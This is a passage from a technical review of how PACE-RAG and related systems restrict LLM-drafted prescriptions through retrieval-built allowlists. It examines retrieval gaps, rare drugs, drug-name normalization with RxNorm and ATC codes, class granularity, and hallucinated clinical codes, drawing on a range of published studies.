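3. The gate matches names reliably, so that one drug under two names counts as the same drug and two different drugs never do.
4. The patient's existing drugs are safe to keep.
5. The system obeys the rules.
6. A reviewer can catch the remaining errors from the decision log.

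Premises 1, 3 and 5 together prevent dangerous hallucinated drugs from being added to the prescription. Premise 4 is also needed for the whole prescription to be safe, because forced retention keeps existing drugs without checking them. It must cover drug combinations too, because if the model meant to replace one drug with another, the patient ends up with both.

If premises 2, 3 and 5 hold, the gate won't remove good drugs from the draft. Premises 1 and 2 are in tension, because a longer list contains more of the needed drugs but also more of the harmful ones. If premise 3 fails, the gate can block a good drug because it doesn't recognize a synonym, or let a bad one in because it confuses two similar names.

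The last premise matters most because the first five do not cover unsafe choices, wrong doses or drugs the model omitted. The log is little help with these errors, and it has no entry for drugs the model never drafted. A reviewer would have to work out independently what the patient needs, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save.

### Other ways to restrict a model's drugs

Several other methods also limit what a model can recommend. They differ in what they compare the drugs with and when they do it:

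| Method | What can get through | Does it stop an invented name? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-grounded allowlist | Drafted drugs that physicians added in similar cases | Yes |
| Fixed formulary | Any drug the hospital approves | Yes |
| Blocklist | Anything not listed as harmful | No |
| Closed output vocabulary | Any drug on the list used in training | Yes |
| Constrained decoding | Any text that fits a set pattern or list | Yes, if the list contains only real drugs |
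| Self-critique | Whatever the model still favors on reflection | Not reliably |

If a new drug has to be on both a formulary and the allowlist, the formulary can block a withdrawn drug, such as rofecoxib, that the allowlist would permit because it appears in old patient records.

A blocklist lets a drug through unless someone has listed it, so "velicapone" would pass. It works best against known dangers, including dangerous combinations. *From Scores to Safe Sets* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using one model's drug scores to choose a prescription with a limited number of interactions, drawing on 151 drugs and a list of 1,425 interacting pairs. The simplest method repeatedly finds an interacting pair and drops the lower-scoring drug, then fills the gaps with the highest-scoring drugs that still fit. The most thorough method uses an optimizer to choose the whole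 set at once.

The optimizer did better because a high-scoring drug may interact with several others, and keeping it can exclude drugs with a higher combined score. But the gain was small. Under the strictest limit, Jaccard similarity to the physicians' prescriptions was 0.403 for the optimizer, 0.396 for the best one-at-a-time method and 0.379 for the simplest. PACE-RAG's gate checks each name separately and has no list of interacting pairs, so it can pass two allowlisted drugs that interact.

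A language model with a closed output vocabulary chooses from a fixed list of drugs, as SafeDrug does. *Large Language Model Distilling Medication Recommendation Model* (2024) describes LEADER, which replaces the layer that picks a language model's next word with one that scores each drug on the list. The model can therefore read text but not write it. This approach requires training, and the model needs retraining before it can recommend a newly approved drug. PACE-RAG needs no such training, and a new drug can reach its allowlist as soon as records of the drug's use enter the store. LEADER's list is also the same for every patient, so it has the same weakness as a formulary.

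Constrained decoding applies the limit as the model writes. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. As *GrammarRL* (2026) explains, the program blocks every token that could not lead to a valid output and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one again.

That last step can make a model more likely to name drugs it had given a low probability. Suppose each drug name is a single token, and the model gives safinamide 80%, entacapone 5%, rasagiline 1% and ending the list 14%. If safinamide is not on the allowlist, the program blocks it and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.20. Entacapone rises to 25% without any new evidence for it, rasagiline rises to 5%, and ending the list rises to 70%. A gate would delete safinamide and put nothing in its place.

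Names that span several tokens cause a further problem, because the program checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how much probability the model assigns to it. If the allowlist includes "rasagiline" but not "ramipril", a model that has written "ra" as the start of "ramipril" might have to finish with "rasagiline".

*ChopChop* (2025) defines constrained decoding as sound if every output satisfies the constraint, and complete if the model has some chance of producing every output that does. Soundness gives the same guarantee as the set rule, that every new drug is on the list. But constrained decoding leaves less for a reviewer to see, because the model never finishes writing a blocked name and so the log contains no refused drug.

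Self-critique uses no list. In MedReflect, the version of this method that Huh and colleagues used for comparison, the model writes a question about possible errors in its draft, answers it and revises the prescription. This can restore a forgotten drug, which a gate cannot do. But the model critiques the draft with the same knowledge it used to write it, so a model that treated velicapone as a real drug may well approve it again. In a test on the Korean data, adding MedReflect lowered F1 from 76.65 to 72.68, while adding PACE-RAG's evidence analysis and gate raised it to 81.01. Huh and colleagues adapted MedReflect, originally a training method, to work through prompts alone, so the test may understate what it can do.

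### An earlier check on drug names

Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, built a drug-name check for a different task, in which a model they trained translates Japanese reports of suspected side effects into English for the drug company GSK. A wrong drug name in such a report could hide a real danger or put the blame on the wrong product. Hakim and colleagues treat this as a "never event", a medical term for a serious, preventable error that should never happen. For such errors they want a hard guardrail, which gives a yes-or-no answer, instead of a soft one, which estimates how likely an error is.

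Their check, called MISMATCH, uses a company dictionary to find the drug names in the original report and in the translation. It treats a brand name and its generic equivalent as the same drug. If a name appears in only one of the texts, the check fails and the case goes to software or a person for correction. MISMATCH can catch a missing drug as well as an added one because the original report contains the correct drug names. PACE-RAG's gate has no such original to compare a draft with.

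Reviewers found drug-name errors in 59% of the model's 210 translations. In a random sample of 20 cases, MISMATCH caught every drug name that the model had hallucinated spontaneously, but 20 cases are too few to show that such errors cannot get through. MISMATCH missed some misspellings when the translation also contained the correct spelling, because it matched the correct name and the misspelled one was not in the dictionary.

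The same weakness should apply to an invented name. If "velicapone" replaced a real drug in the translation, MISMATCH would flag the missing drug. If it appeared as an extra drug, the dictionary would not list it as a drug, so the translation would probably pass the check. PACE-RAG avoids this by having the model write its draft as a list with one drug per line, so the gate can refuse a name without recognizing it as a drug.

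Hakim and colleagues also tried a soft guardrail that measured how uncertain the model was about each word. The model was slightly more uncertain in the translations that reviewers judged accurate. For this model, at least, flagging only the uncertain words would have missed many of the mistakes.

A revised version of the work appeared in *Scientific Reports* as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (2025). Few studies seem to have built directly on it. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, lists it among only six studies on guardrails, documentation and similar support systems.

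Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, cite it as a guardrail for a single field and test whether rule-based checks work across models and clinical tasks. Their program applies five checks, including whether the answer is complete and whether the model has exceeded its authority. If an answer fails, the program asks the model to repair it. If that doesn't work, a clinician takes over. With this handoff, at most 6% of the outputs that reached users broke a rule for any of the five models in the main test, compared with 0% to 50%, depending on the model, without it.

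PACE-RAG's gate has no equivalent handoff and deletes any drug it refuses. If it instead held the drug for a clinician to decide on, a wrongful rejection might cause only a short delay. But the clinician would have more to read, and in the study by Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, more than half of the weakest model's answers were blocked or handed off.

An emergency physician also reviewed 50 outputs from Llama 3.1 70B without knowing what the program had decided. The program had intercepted 20 of them and replaced them with messages such as advice to consult a provider, so all 20 lacked critical information, though none was harmful. Of the 30 that had passed every check, the physician rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically so. All five were errors of clinical reasoning, including an inappropriate drug recommendation. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true rate of potentially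 harmful answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

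## What retrieval puts on the list and what it misses

A useful allowlist includes the drugs a patient needs and excludes those that would do harm. Whether it does depends on what the store contains and what the search retrieves from it.

### Where the list can come from

| Source | What puts a drug on the list | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | Experts recommend it for the condition | Says little about unusual patients or several illnesses at once |
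| Drug labels | A regulator has approved it for the condition | Leaves out common uses that nobody submitted for approval |
| Indication tables | A database pairs it with the condition | Contains nothing about the individual patient |
| Past prescriptions | Physicians gave it to similar patients | Includes physicians' mistakes and misses rare drugs |

Guidelines go through the most careful review, but they sometimes contradict each other. Jiang and colleagues inspected the 23 cases in which their program agreed least with the physicians. In six of them, the Beers Criteria for older patients conflicted with intensive care guidelines, for instance over giving benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, to patients with delirium. The program's two agents went back and forth until they ran out of rounds, without reaching a clear prescription. An allowlist built from both documents would hide the conflict,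 because it would include any drug that one of them recommends and, as a plain list of names, couldn't show that the other advises against it.

Drug labels can also omit routine uses. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks hospital prescriptions against reference material, including package inserts. Hospitals routinely use saline to dissolve other drugs and flush intravenous lines, but the inserts do not list these uses as indications, so the system's language model wrongly flagged saline as a mismatch. A gate with an allowlist built from the same inserts would delete it. The reference material still raised the system's F1 for finding prescription problems from 0.449 to 0.656, and a later verification step raised it to 0.864.

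Databases can be much broader than a set of guidelines. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) presents DrugClaw, a program that answers questions about drugs from more than seventy curated resources, some of which cover indications. It is designed to search further when the evidence is thin and to refuse to answer when there is none. *SafeRx* combines regulatory and pharmacological sources into one store, but that store has no data on patients' kidney function, laboratory results or medication histories. A list drawn from such a store could therefore include a drug that treats the condition but that the patient cannot take.

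PACE-RAG builds its list from past prescriptions, which include common off-label uses and come from patients with several illnesses at once. Because the list reflects what physicians prescribed, it can also include their mistakes.

### Guidelines against similar patients

Huh and colleagues compared retrieval sources on the Korean data. F1 was 0.694 with guidelines alone, 0.810 with similar patients alone, and 0.801 with both. They suggest that long guideline passages distract the model.

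Qwen3-8B scored about 0.756 from the draft prompt alone, without retrieval, and scored lower with guideline passages. The passages made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

Patient records scored higher, but the comparison favors them. F1 measures agreement with physicians at one hospital, and the records come from that same hospital, so they reflect its prescribing habits. Where guidelines treat several drugs as equally good, the records point to the one that local neurologists usually pick, which raises the F1 score.

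The guideline store was also small. For Parkinson's disease, it held three review articles published between 2014 and 2019. For a separate test on the Boston data, it held six guidelines covering two types of pneumonia, heart failure, sepsis, blood clots and diabetes, although the hospital's patients had thousands of other conditions.

The source may also not be the only thing that changed. The guideline result of 0.694 is nearly the same as the 0.697 for a comparison system that puts guideline passages straight into the prompt and has no gate. If the two are the same system, the test compared a gated system with an ungated one.

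None of these scores measures safety, but a blinded comparison by three Parkinson's specialists comes closer. They compared 30 pairs of answers from PACE-RAG and the guideline system, and rated PACE-RAG equal or better on safety more than 70% of the time. That figure includes ties, and the two systems can reach the same prescription. In the one example that Huh and colleagues publish, both continued amantadine. The ratings therefore give some reassurance that records are no more dangerous than guidelines, but they don't show that a list of local prescriptions keeps unsuitable drugs out.

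### How PACE-RAG searches

PACE-RAG searches by meaning, using an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

PACE-RAG compares a phrase from the patient's own account with the same part of other patients' notes, and a phrase from the physician's assessment with other assessments. Two texts whose vectors point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. PACE-RAG discards any record that scores below 0.9 and keeps at most seven per phrase. On the Korean data, this worked slightly better than keyword search, with an F1 of 81.01 out of 100 against 79.04.

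The Korean records cover 3,449 visits by 266 patients, but the searchable store holds only the latest note for each patient. If a physician added a drug at an earlier visit, the latest note may list it without showing when or why. The model must leave out any drug that the records do not clearly show as new, so it may leave out many that were added for the problem in question.

Huh and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of cases on the Korean data. The scores are F1 out of 100:

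| Most cases allowed per phrase | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 79.18 | 79.59 | 80.99 |
| Seven | 78.27 | 79.21 | 81.01 |
| Ten | 78.59 | 78.59 | 81.00 |

A strict threshold gives the best results, but at 0.9, allowing ten cases instead of three changes nothing. The most likely explanation is that few records pass, because a short phrase rarely matches a whole section of a note that closely. If so, the limit of seven rarely matters, and many searches may return nothing. Huh and colleagues do not report how often that happened.

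It would be good to know this, because the gate refuses every new drug after an empty search, just as it does when the model classifies the patient as stable and no search runs.

*TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach, letting the model prescribe from its own knowledge, without a filter, when retrieval finds no cases. The system looks for patients whose records share many word sequences with the current one, and it supplies no cases if none is similar enough. When BioMistral, a small medical model, worked without retrieved cases, 73% of the drug terms it produced matched no valid ATC code, compared with 33% when it had cases. PACE-RAG's empty list would block all the invalid terms, but also any good suggestions.

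Retrieval can also miss drugs because of the phrases chosen. Huh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade from 1 to 5 how well the phrases fitted the drugs physicians prescribed or, when the model chose none, whether that was right. The average was 3.79, and more than half of cases scored 4 or 5, which leaves a sizable minority with phrases of doubtful use.

F1 stayed between 80.70 and 81.01 whether the limit was one, two, three or five phrases. But that test covered only the Korean patients, who all have the same main disease. A hospital patient with sepsis, kidney failure, diabetes and an irregular heartbeat needs drugs for all four conditions, and PACE-RAG searches for at most two of those conditions.

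### How much of the retrieved evidence is relevant

Huh and colleagues also measured the precision of retrieval, which is the share of different drugs in the retrieved cases that the patient's own physician prescribed. With seven cases, precision was 37.2% for PACE-RAG and 33.2% for TreatRAG. TreatRAG reached 49.3% with only the best match, and its precision fell as weaker matches brought in more unrelated drugs.

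Precision was 37.2%, so more than six in ten retrieved drugs were not on the physician's prescription. Some of these would have been reasonable alternatives. But the matches can include drugs the patient was already taking, such as levodopa, which need no support from the allowlist, so precision for new drugs alone is probably lower.

The safety argument also requires the list's recall, the share of needed new drugs that appear on it. Without that figure, it's impossible to tell how many of PACE-RAG's wrongful rejections occurred because the search missed the drug.

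The figures were much higher in a second check, in which GPT-4o judged 96.4% of the drugs extracted for the Korean lists and 83.5% of those for the Boston lists to be clinically relevant. But GPT-4o had very lenient instructions to answer "relevant" when uncertain, to accept indirect links, and to accept any drug that is a standard treatment for another of the patient's diagnoses. Under those rules, an opioid for a broken hip would count as relevant in a search about a urinary tract infection if the record also listed the fracture. A condition-specific list should exclude such a drug, so the check is weak evidence that the lists are specific.

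Of the 157 health care studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only 47 evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer, and only 22 checked the evidence in fine detail. People assessed the results in 94 studies, but just 26 of those reported how far the assessors agreed. The final answer can look good even when retrieval is poor, especially if the model could have answered correctly without it. An allowlist removes that safety margin because it deletes any correct drug that retrieval missed.

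### Scrambling the search

If the allowlist matters, replacing the evidence behind it with irrelevant material should worsen the results. Huh and colleagues tried four such replacements. The table also includes their result for copying the patient's previous prescription, which involves no search.

| Evidence used | F1, Korean data | F1, Boston data |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phrases and cases | 80.84 | 47.22 |
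| A phrase from a different patient | 79.72 | 45.07 |
| A generic diagnosis as the phrase | 79.18 | 40.02 |
| Randomly chosen cases | 79.10 | 44.79 |
| Cases with low similarity | 78.98 | 46.74 |
| None: copy the previous prescription | 80.06 | 40.57 |

Using random cases instead of relevant ones lowered the score by only 1.74 points on the Korean data and 2.43 on the Boston data. Huh and colleagues take these drops as evidence that relevant cases help. They do, but the benefit is very small for a system whose new drugs are all supposed to depend on those cases.

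Part of the reason is that F1 mostly measures continuing drugs, and forced retention keeps those regardless of what the search finds. The Korean store also contains only 31 drug names, and all its patients have Parkinson's disease, so even a random patient's drugs are often plausible.

But the Korean results also suggest that good retrieval may help mainly by returning very little. All four scrambled versions did worse than copying the old prescription, and the normal version did only 0.78 points better. The full system correctly adds less than 1% of newly prescribed drugs, so good retrieval can't be helping much by supplying drugs that patients need. Randomly chosen cases always give the model some drugs to extract, which lets more of the draft's guesses through the gate. A strict search often leaves the list empty and the old prescription unchanged. This would also explain why F1 rises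 with the threshold. Counting the empty lists would show whether this explanation is right.

In Boston, the program with random cases still beat copying by 4.22 points, almost two-thirds of the normal system's lead. With low-similarity cases, it kept more than nine-tenths of that lead. Many hospital patients receive the same routine drugs, such as heparins and laxatives, so almost any set of cases can support them. The diagnosis phrase seems to matter more than the retrieved patients. With a generic diagnosis, F1 fell to 40.02, slightly below copying. It fell almost as far, to 40.86, when Huh and colleagues removed the step where the model infers which drugs physicians added for the problem.

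We therefore can't use F1 to confirm that the list suits the patient. A list drawn from random patients would still keep out invented drugs, but it could allow a real drug meant for another illness, and F1 would hardly change.

### Rare drugs and rare diseases

A search that reads a handful of cases favors common drugs. If a share *p* of similar patients received a drug, and the search returns *k* of those patients at random, the chance that at least one of them received it is:

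1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share of similar patients who received the drug | Chance with 3 cases | Chance with 7 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | 99% |
| 1 in 5 | 49% | 79% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 7% |

A drug that physicians use for one similar patient in twenty will usually be missing from the list, even when the search works perfectly. It may be a poor choice for most patients but the right one for someone who can't tolerate the usual treatment.

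Retrieval can also miss drugs for rare diseases because the store holds too few similar cases. In nine of the 23 worst cases that Jiang and colleagues inspected, the patient's diagnosis appeared fewer than three times in the program's bank of past cases. The search returned generic drugs, and the program missed the one specific to the disease. It did better once the bank had accumulated similar cases. Their program has no allowlist, so its model could in principle have supplied the missing drug from memory. An allowlist built from the search results would have blocked that drug even if the model had recommended it.

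In the version of the Boston data that Liu and colleagues used, 9,699 of 25,809 diagnoses each appeared in the records of fewer than 50 patients. About one patient in seven had at least one of these rare diagnoses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps with rare diseases too, but their results vary by model. For patients with a diagnosis found in fewer than 100 people, retrieving similar cases raised BioGPT's F1 from 0.14 to 0.33. BioMistral's F1 stayed at 0.27 for these patients, although retrieval raised it from 0.23 to 0.54 across all patients. These are small, older models. A stronger one might make better use of a few distant matches, but it still could not find a drug in cases that don't contain it.

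### The case of olanzapine

In the Korean data, physicians prescribed 24 differently named drugs to the test patients. The store contains all of these names except olanzapine, an antipsychotic. No search can return a drug absent from the store, so the gate would prevent PACE-RAG from adding olanzapine for any patient, whatever the note contained.

An absence like this is unsurprising in a store of 266 patients. If physicians give a drug to one Parkinson's patient in 300, there is a 41% chance that none of the 266 received it.

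Here the refusal might well protect the patient. Olanzapine blocks dopamine receptors, and Parkinson's disease already leaves the brain short of dopamine, so the drug can make movement worse. Neurologists generally avoid it, and for patients with hallucinations they tend to choose quetiapine or clozapine, both of which are in the store.

But the gate would be right only by luck, because its rule doesn't take dopamine into account. The store also contains risperidone, another antipsychotic that neurologists usually avoid in Parkinson's disease for the same reason. If a retrieved note showed that a physician had added risperidone for hallucinations, the drug would go on the allowlist and the gate would approve it. The same could have happened with olanzapine if the patient who took it had been in the store instead of the test set.

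The refusal also does not apply to someone already taking the drug. The published data do not show whether the test patient was starting or continuing olanzapine. If olanzapine was in the active history, forced retention would have kept it on the list.

A physician may also have had a good reason to prescribe the drug, such as a serious psychiatric illness that came before the Parkinson's disease. The log entry would be the same with or without such a reason, because the refusal depends only on which 266 patients happened to be in the store.

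### Old records

Stores also go out of date. The Korean patients were diagnosed between 2010 and 2023, and the store keeps each patient's latest note, however old. A patient who last visited in 2012 therefore contributes a note that reflects 2012 prescribing. The search ranks notes by similarity and gives no preference to recent ones, so a drug that has since been withdrawn can stay on the list.

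New drugs have the opposite problem. A drug approved last month has not been prescribed yet, so the gate blocks it until physicians prescribe it without the program's help and their notes enter the store. That could take a long time if most physicians at a hospital came to rely on the program.

Guidelines also go out of date. The oldest of the three Parkinson's articles dates from 2014, before European regulators approved safinamide or opicapone, both of which the Korean physicians prescribed.

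Deleting old notes would help keep withdrawn drugs off the list, but it would shrink a store that is already too small to cover rare drugs. Checking the list against a current formulary avoids that problem, but it doesn't add new drugs.

### When the evidence is there but the search misses it

A larger and newer store would still leave retrieval misses, in which the evidence exists but doesn't reach the model. The developer of an experimental medication-review system kept a register of such failures in early 2026. The system uses six language-model agents to write a care plan for a pharmacist. Each failure gets a permanent entry with its cause, and an entry closes only when a tested fix, usually a check written in ordinary code, prevents a repeat. By the end of March the register had 31 entries, 21 of them closed.

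The entries come from 81 runs on four synthetic patients, so they can't show how often such failures occur in practice. They do show in unusual detail how a search goes wrong:

| What went wrong | Example | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The right passage ranked too low | Dosing tables for digoxin, a heart drug, were in the store but did not reach the model for a patient with severe kidney disease | Closed |
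| Results varied between runs | The same patient produced different evidence, and searches about warfarin returned labels for rivaroxaban, another blood thinner | Closed |
| The store cut documents badly | Passages broke off in the middle of a sentence or a dosing table | Closed |
| The system ran out of searches | It used all three on other risks and never looked up alternative antibiotics for a urinary tract infection | Open |
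| The evidence named only a class | The search found a warning about "sedating antihistamines" but nothing on diphenhydramine, which is one | Deferred |
| Drug-name labels were missing | A filter treated relevant passages as unrelated because their drug-name field was empty | Deferred |

Several of these would matter more in a system with an allowlist. PACE-RAG's limit of two phrases, like the limit of three searches, would keep drugs for any problem outside the limit off the list. If results varied between runs, the gate could approve a drug for a patient and later refuse it for the same patient. A program that reads drug names from a labeled field would omit a drug whenever somebody left the field blank.

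The developer added mandatory retrieval to address the missing digoxin tables. Ordinary code searches the patient's record for two high-risk drugs, digoxin and warfarin. If it finds one, together with a warning sign such as a high blood level, a symptom of poisoning or an interacting drug, it checks whether the search results include the required documents, seven for digoxin and three for warfarin. It fetches any missing documents by file name, regardless of their similarity ranking.

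In one run, for an 82-year-old man with digoxin poisoning, three searches returned 20 passages each, but the code still had to add material from five of the seven required documents. In the later rounds of testing, the model received and cited the required documents in seven of nine runs that involved either drug.

Mandatory retrieval works because somebody has decided in advance which documents matter. The developer had done this for two drugs and planned to extend it to opioids and benzodiazepines as classes. Mandatory retrieval also starts from drugs the patient already takes, whereas an allowlist has to cover drugs the patient has never had. To support an allowlist, the code would have to start from the condition. For a patient whose levodopa wears off early, it would always fetch the current guidance on that problem, whatever similar patients had received. Experts could cover common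 and dangerous conditions this way with a manageable amount of work, but nobody is likely to have written rules for rare conditions, where the search is weakest.

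## Matching drug names and classes

Even if the search finds the right drug, the gate still has to match it to the name in the draft. Huh and colleagues' Boston prompt requires an "exact string match", so the two names must agree character for character. A real drug therefore fails if the allowlist contains it only under another name.

### One drug under several names

The Korean drug list has separate entries for "Carbidopa", "carbidopa" and "Carbidopa monohydrate". These are all the same drug, so the 31 names in the store stand for only 29 drugs. Eleven of the names include a salt, a chemical partner that makes a drug more stable or easier to absorb. Others leave it out, such as "Pramipexole", although pramipexole tablets also contain a salt. Spelling varies too, as in "Safinamide mesilate" and "Benztropine mesylate", which name the same salt.

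Suppose similar patients received "Safinamide mesilate" and the model drafts "safinamide". A program that compares strings would remove the drug as unsupported.

Forced retention can also cause errors when the same drug appears under two names. If the active history contains "Carbidopa monohydrate" and the model drafts "Carbidopa", the program treats them as different drugs. If "Carbidopa" is on the allowlist, the final prescription contains the drug twice. If it isn't, the log lists carbidopa monohydrate as kept and carbidopa as removed.

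In PACE-RAG, a language model compares the names, so it may ignore differences in capitalization or salt form. Its instructions demand an exact match but also tell it to adopt the wording of the retrieved cases. Huh and colleagues do not report how often the model accepts a synonym, and they describe converting drugs to standard names only for the Boston data. If their scoring compares the Korean names as written, PACE-RAG may have recommended some of the new drugs it seems to miss, but under other names.

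Accepting near-matches would be risky, because similar spelling is a poor guide to whether two names refer to the same drug. "Safinamide mesilate" is nine characters longer than "safinamide", yet both names refer to the same drug. Changing three letters turns hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, into hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. Three changes also turn the invented "velicapone" into opicapone, a real Parkinson's drug, so a gate that tolerated three changes could approve an invented name.

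### From a written name to a standard one

Normalization replaces each written name with a standard identifier before the comparison. RxNorm, a catalog from the US National Library of Medicine, gives each active ingredient a number and links brand names, salts and products to it. ATC codes can then be attached to the ingredient.

Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *RxMap*, describe a program that identifies a drug's ingredients in two ways and compares the results. Ordinary code finds the closest name in RxNorm and follows the links to an ingredient, while a language model reads the original text and lists the active ingredients. If the two answers agree, the program accepts them with high confidence. If they differ, it looks up both answers in RxNorm again, which resolves synonyms such as "aspirin" and "acetylsalicylic acid". If they still differ, it searches RxNorm for the largest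 combination of the model's ingredients that has an entry, then for the remaining ingredients, and labels the result low confidence.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the name in RxNorm | "Univasc" is a brand of moexipril, a blood pressure drug | The name is misspelled or cut off, or RxNorm lacks the drug |
| Reduce it to the active ingredient | "Morphine hydrochloride" becomes morphine | The program drops a word that matters |
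| Keep combinations together | "Advil PM" becomes ibuprofen with diphenhydramine | The program loses an ingredient |
| Attach an ATC code | Moexipril becomes C09AA13 | One drug has several codes, or two products share one |

Korpela and colleagues tested the program on 22,624 medication names from a US health survey. RxNorm matching alone reached an F1 of 0.859, failing on truncated entries such as "SULFAMET". Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash raised F1 to 0.966, and adding the smaller GPT-5-nano instead raised it to 0.906. Most of the remaining errors were in the low-confidence group. They included wrong salt forms and herbal supplements that the program replaced with an active compound. The Korean store contains one such supplement, a ginkgo extract.

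In *Aioli*, Parry, Pera and colleagues (2025) normalized nearly 60 million drug records from reports of suspected side effects submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Their program matched 94.1% of the records to RxNorm or an extension that covers drugs sold outside the United States, but found a single ATC code for only 80.4%. In a sample of 122 records, 106 of the program's 115 RxNorm matches were correct, and 94 of its 100 ATC codes were correct.

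Some of the errors would be dangerous in a gate because they produced the name of another real drug. When the brand name and ingredient in one record contradicted each other, the program chose omeprazole instead of pantoprazole. It also shortened isosorbide mononitrate, an angina drug, to isosorbide, a different drug.

ATC codes are harder to assign because they depend on what a drug is for. Finasteride has one code as a low-dose treatment for baldness and another as a higher-dose treatment for an enlarged prostate. Timolol has different codes for tablets and eye drops. Aioli uses the dose and the route to choose between codes, and assigns none if the record doesn't contain enough information to choose. PACE-RAG's drafts contain neither doses nor routes, so a program often could not make that choice. Different combination products can also share a code. For example, levodopa with carbidopa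 and levodopa with benserazide are both coded N04BA02.

For these reasons, a gate should compare active ingredients and use ATC only to find a drug's class.

Drug names in clinical notes can be even messier. *ATCodeR*, a dictionary-based program, converted 88.5% of 935 drug terms from cancer patients' records. It failed mainly on abbreviations such as "Cisplat" for cisplatin.

Tests on research data can hide these failures when researchers drop the affected records. Huh and colleagues dropped about 15% of the Boston admissions because of mapping errors, but a system in use can't exclude patients whose drugs it doesn't recognize.

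### How broad a class to allow

The opposite error is to approve a drug because its class is on the list. In the Boston test, the drafts and allowlists both consist of classes, so the gate can approve "Heparin group" although no specific drug has been proposed. Approving a broader class covers more drugs. *SafeRx-Agent* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 248 ATC classes at the third level, 840 at the fourth and 5,495 substances at the fifth, an average of about 22 substances per third-level class and 7 per fourth-level class.

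Wang and colleagues argue that third-level classes, which most tests of drug recommendation use, also distort measurements of risk. They calculated how many of the drug pairs in physicians' actual prescriptions interact, first using fourth-level classes and then third-level ones. They did the same for contraindications, where a diagnosis makes a drug unsafe.

| Measure | Fourth-level classes | Third-level classes |
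|---|---|---|
| Interactions, MIMIC-IV | 30.13% | 63.98% |
| Interactions, MIMIC-III | 24.60% | 59.12% |
| Contraindications, MIMIC-IV | 0.43% | 1.06% |
| Contraindications, MIMIC-III | 0.23% | 0.57% |

The prescriptions were the same, so only the labels can explain the difference. Wang and colleagues count two classes as interacting if any drug in one interacts with any drug in the other. Two average third-level classes form about 490 drug pairs, and a single known interaction flags all of them. Two average fourth-level classes form only about 43 pairs.

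This is a good argument against the third level, but the same rule inflates the fourth-level figures. Wang and colleagues don't report figures for single substances, which would show by how much. The choice of interaction list may matter just as much. Huh and colleagues report 7% for physicians' prescriptions in MIMIC-IV, less than a quarter of the fourth-level figure here, although the two studies also used different patients.

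Matching by broad class makes a risk check too strict and an allowlist too lenient. Propranolol and metoprolol, both beta blockers, share the third-level class C07A. The US label for propranolol rules it out for people with asthma, while the label for metoprolol advises caution. If similar patients received metoprolol, a third-level allowlist would also admit propranolol for a patient with asthma. The fourth level separates the two drugs, with propranolol in C07AA and metoprolol in C07AB.

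But the fourth level is sometimes too broad. Pramipexole and cabergoline are both dopamine agonists (N04BC). Cabergoline can damage heart valves and is contraindicated in people with valve disease, but pramipexole is not. An allowlist that contains "Dopamine agonists" would admit both.

A list of single substances would exclude cabergoline if no similar patient had received it. But if those patients had all received ropinirole, the list would also exclude pramipexole, which might suit the patient equally well. One compromise is to count a match in the fourth-level class as support for a new drug, but only when the draft names the substance, and then to check that substance against the patient's other conditions and drugs.

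That second check also needs reliable matching, because it works like a blocklist and lets through any drug it can't match. When building their list of contraindications, Wang and colleagues avoided ambiguous matches by discarding 11,152 drug-label records linked to more than one RxNorm number. Their scoring treats any combination missing from the data as safe, and they acknowledge that their rates are therefore lower bounds.

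### Codes written from memory

Models do badly when they skip the lookup and write the code themselves. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to label hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalog of clinical terms. Without retrieval, between 18.72% and 54.46% of the distinct codes they produced were invalid, depending on the model and the task, meaning the codes broke the catalog's formatting rules and could never have existed. Most had the wrong final digit, which is calculated from the other digits to catch errors.

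Most invented codes appeared rarely, so their share is smaller when every use is counted. By that measure, 11% to 19% of codes did not exist in the current US edition.

In the version with retrieval, a search gave the model five candidate codes for each phrase, and the model picked one. The share of invalid codes fell to zero for GPT-5.2 and 0.02% for each Claude model. But only 16% to 20% of the codes matched the reference answers, compared with 68% to 72% when the models identified the phrases and wrote the codes from memory. A code chosen from a list of real codes is valid, but it can still be wrong because the right code may not be among the five or the model may not pick it.

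The accuracy figures are probably too low. Most of the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system, and they used that system to produce many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favors their product. The scoring also treats a slightly broader or narrower term as wrong. But some answers were clearly wrong. For MCV, a measure of red blood cell size, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave the code for a tumor's largest dimension, which is a real code but from a different catalog.

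Born and colleagues did not include drugs in their test, but *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) reports a small test on 48 medication terms. The model gave the correct code for all 48 terms when it had a lookup tool, and for none when it did not. Without the tool, five of its codes did not exist and the other 43 were real codes for something else, so checking only that each code exists would have caught just five of the 48 errors.

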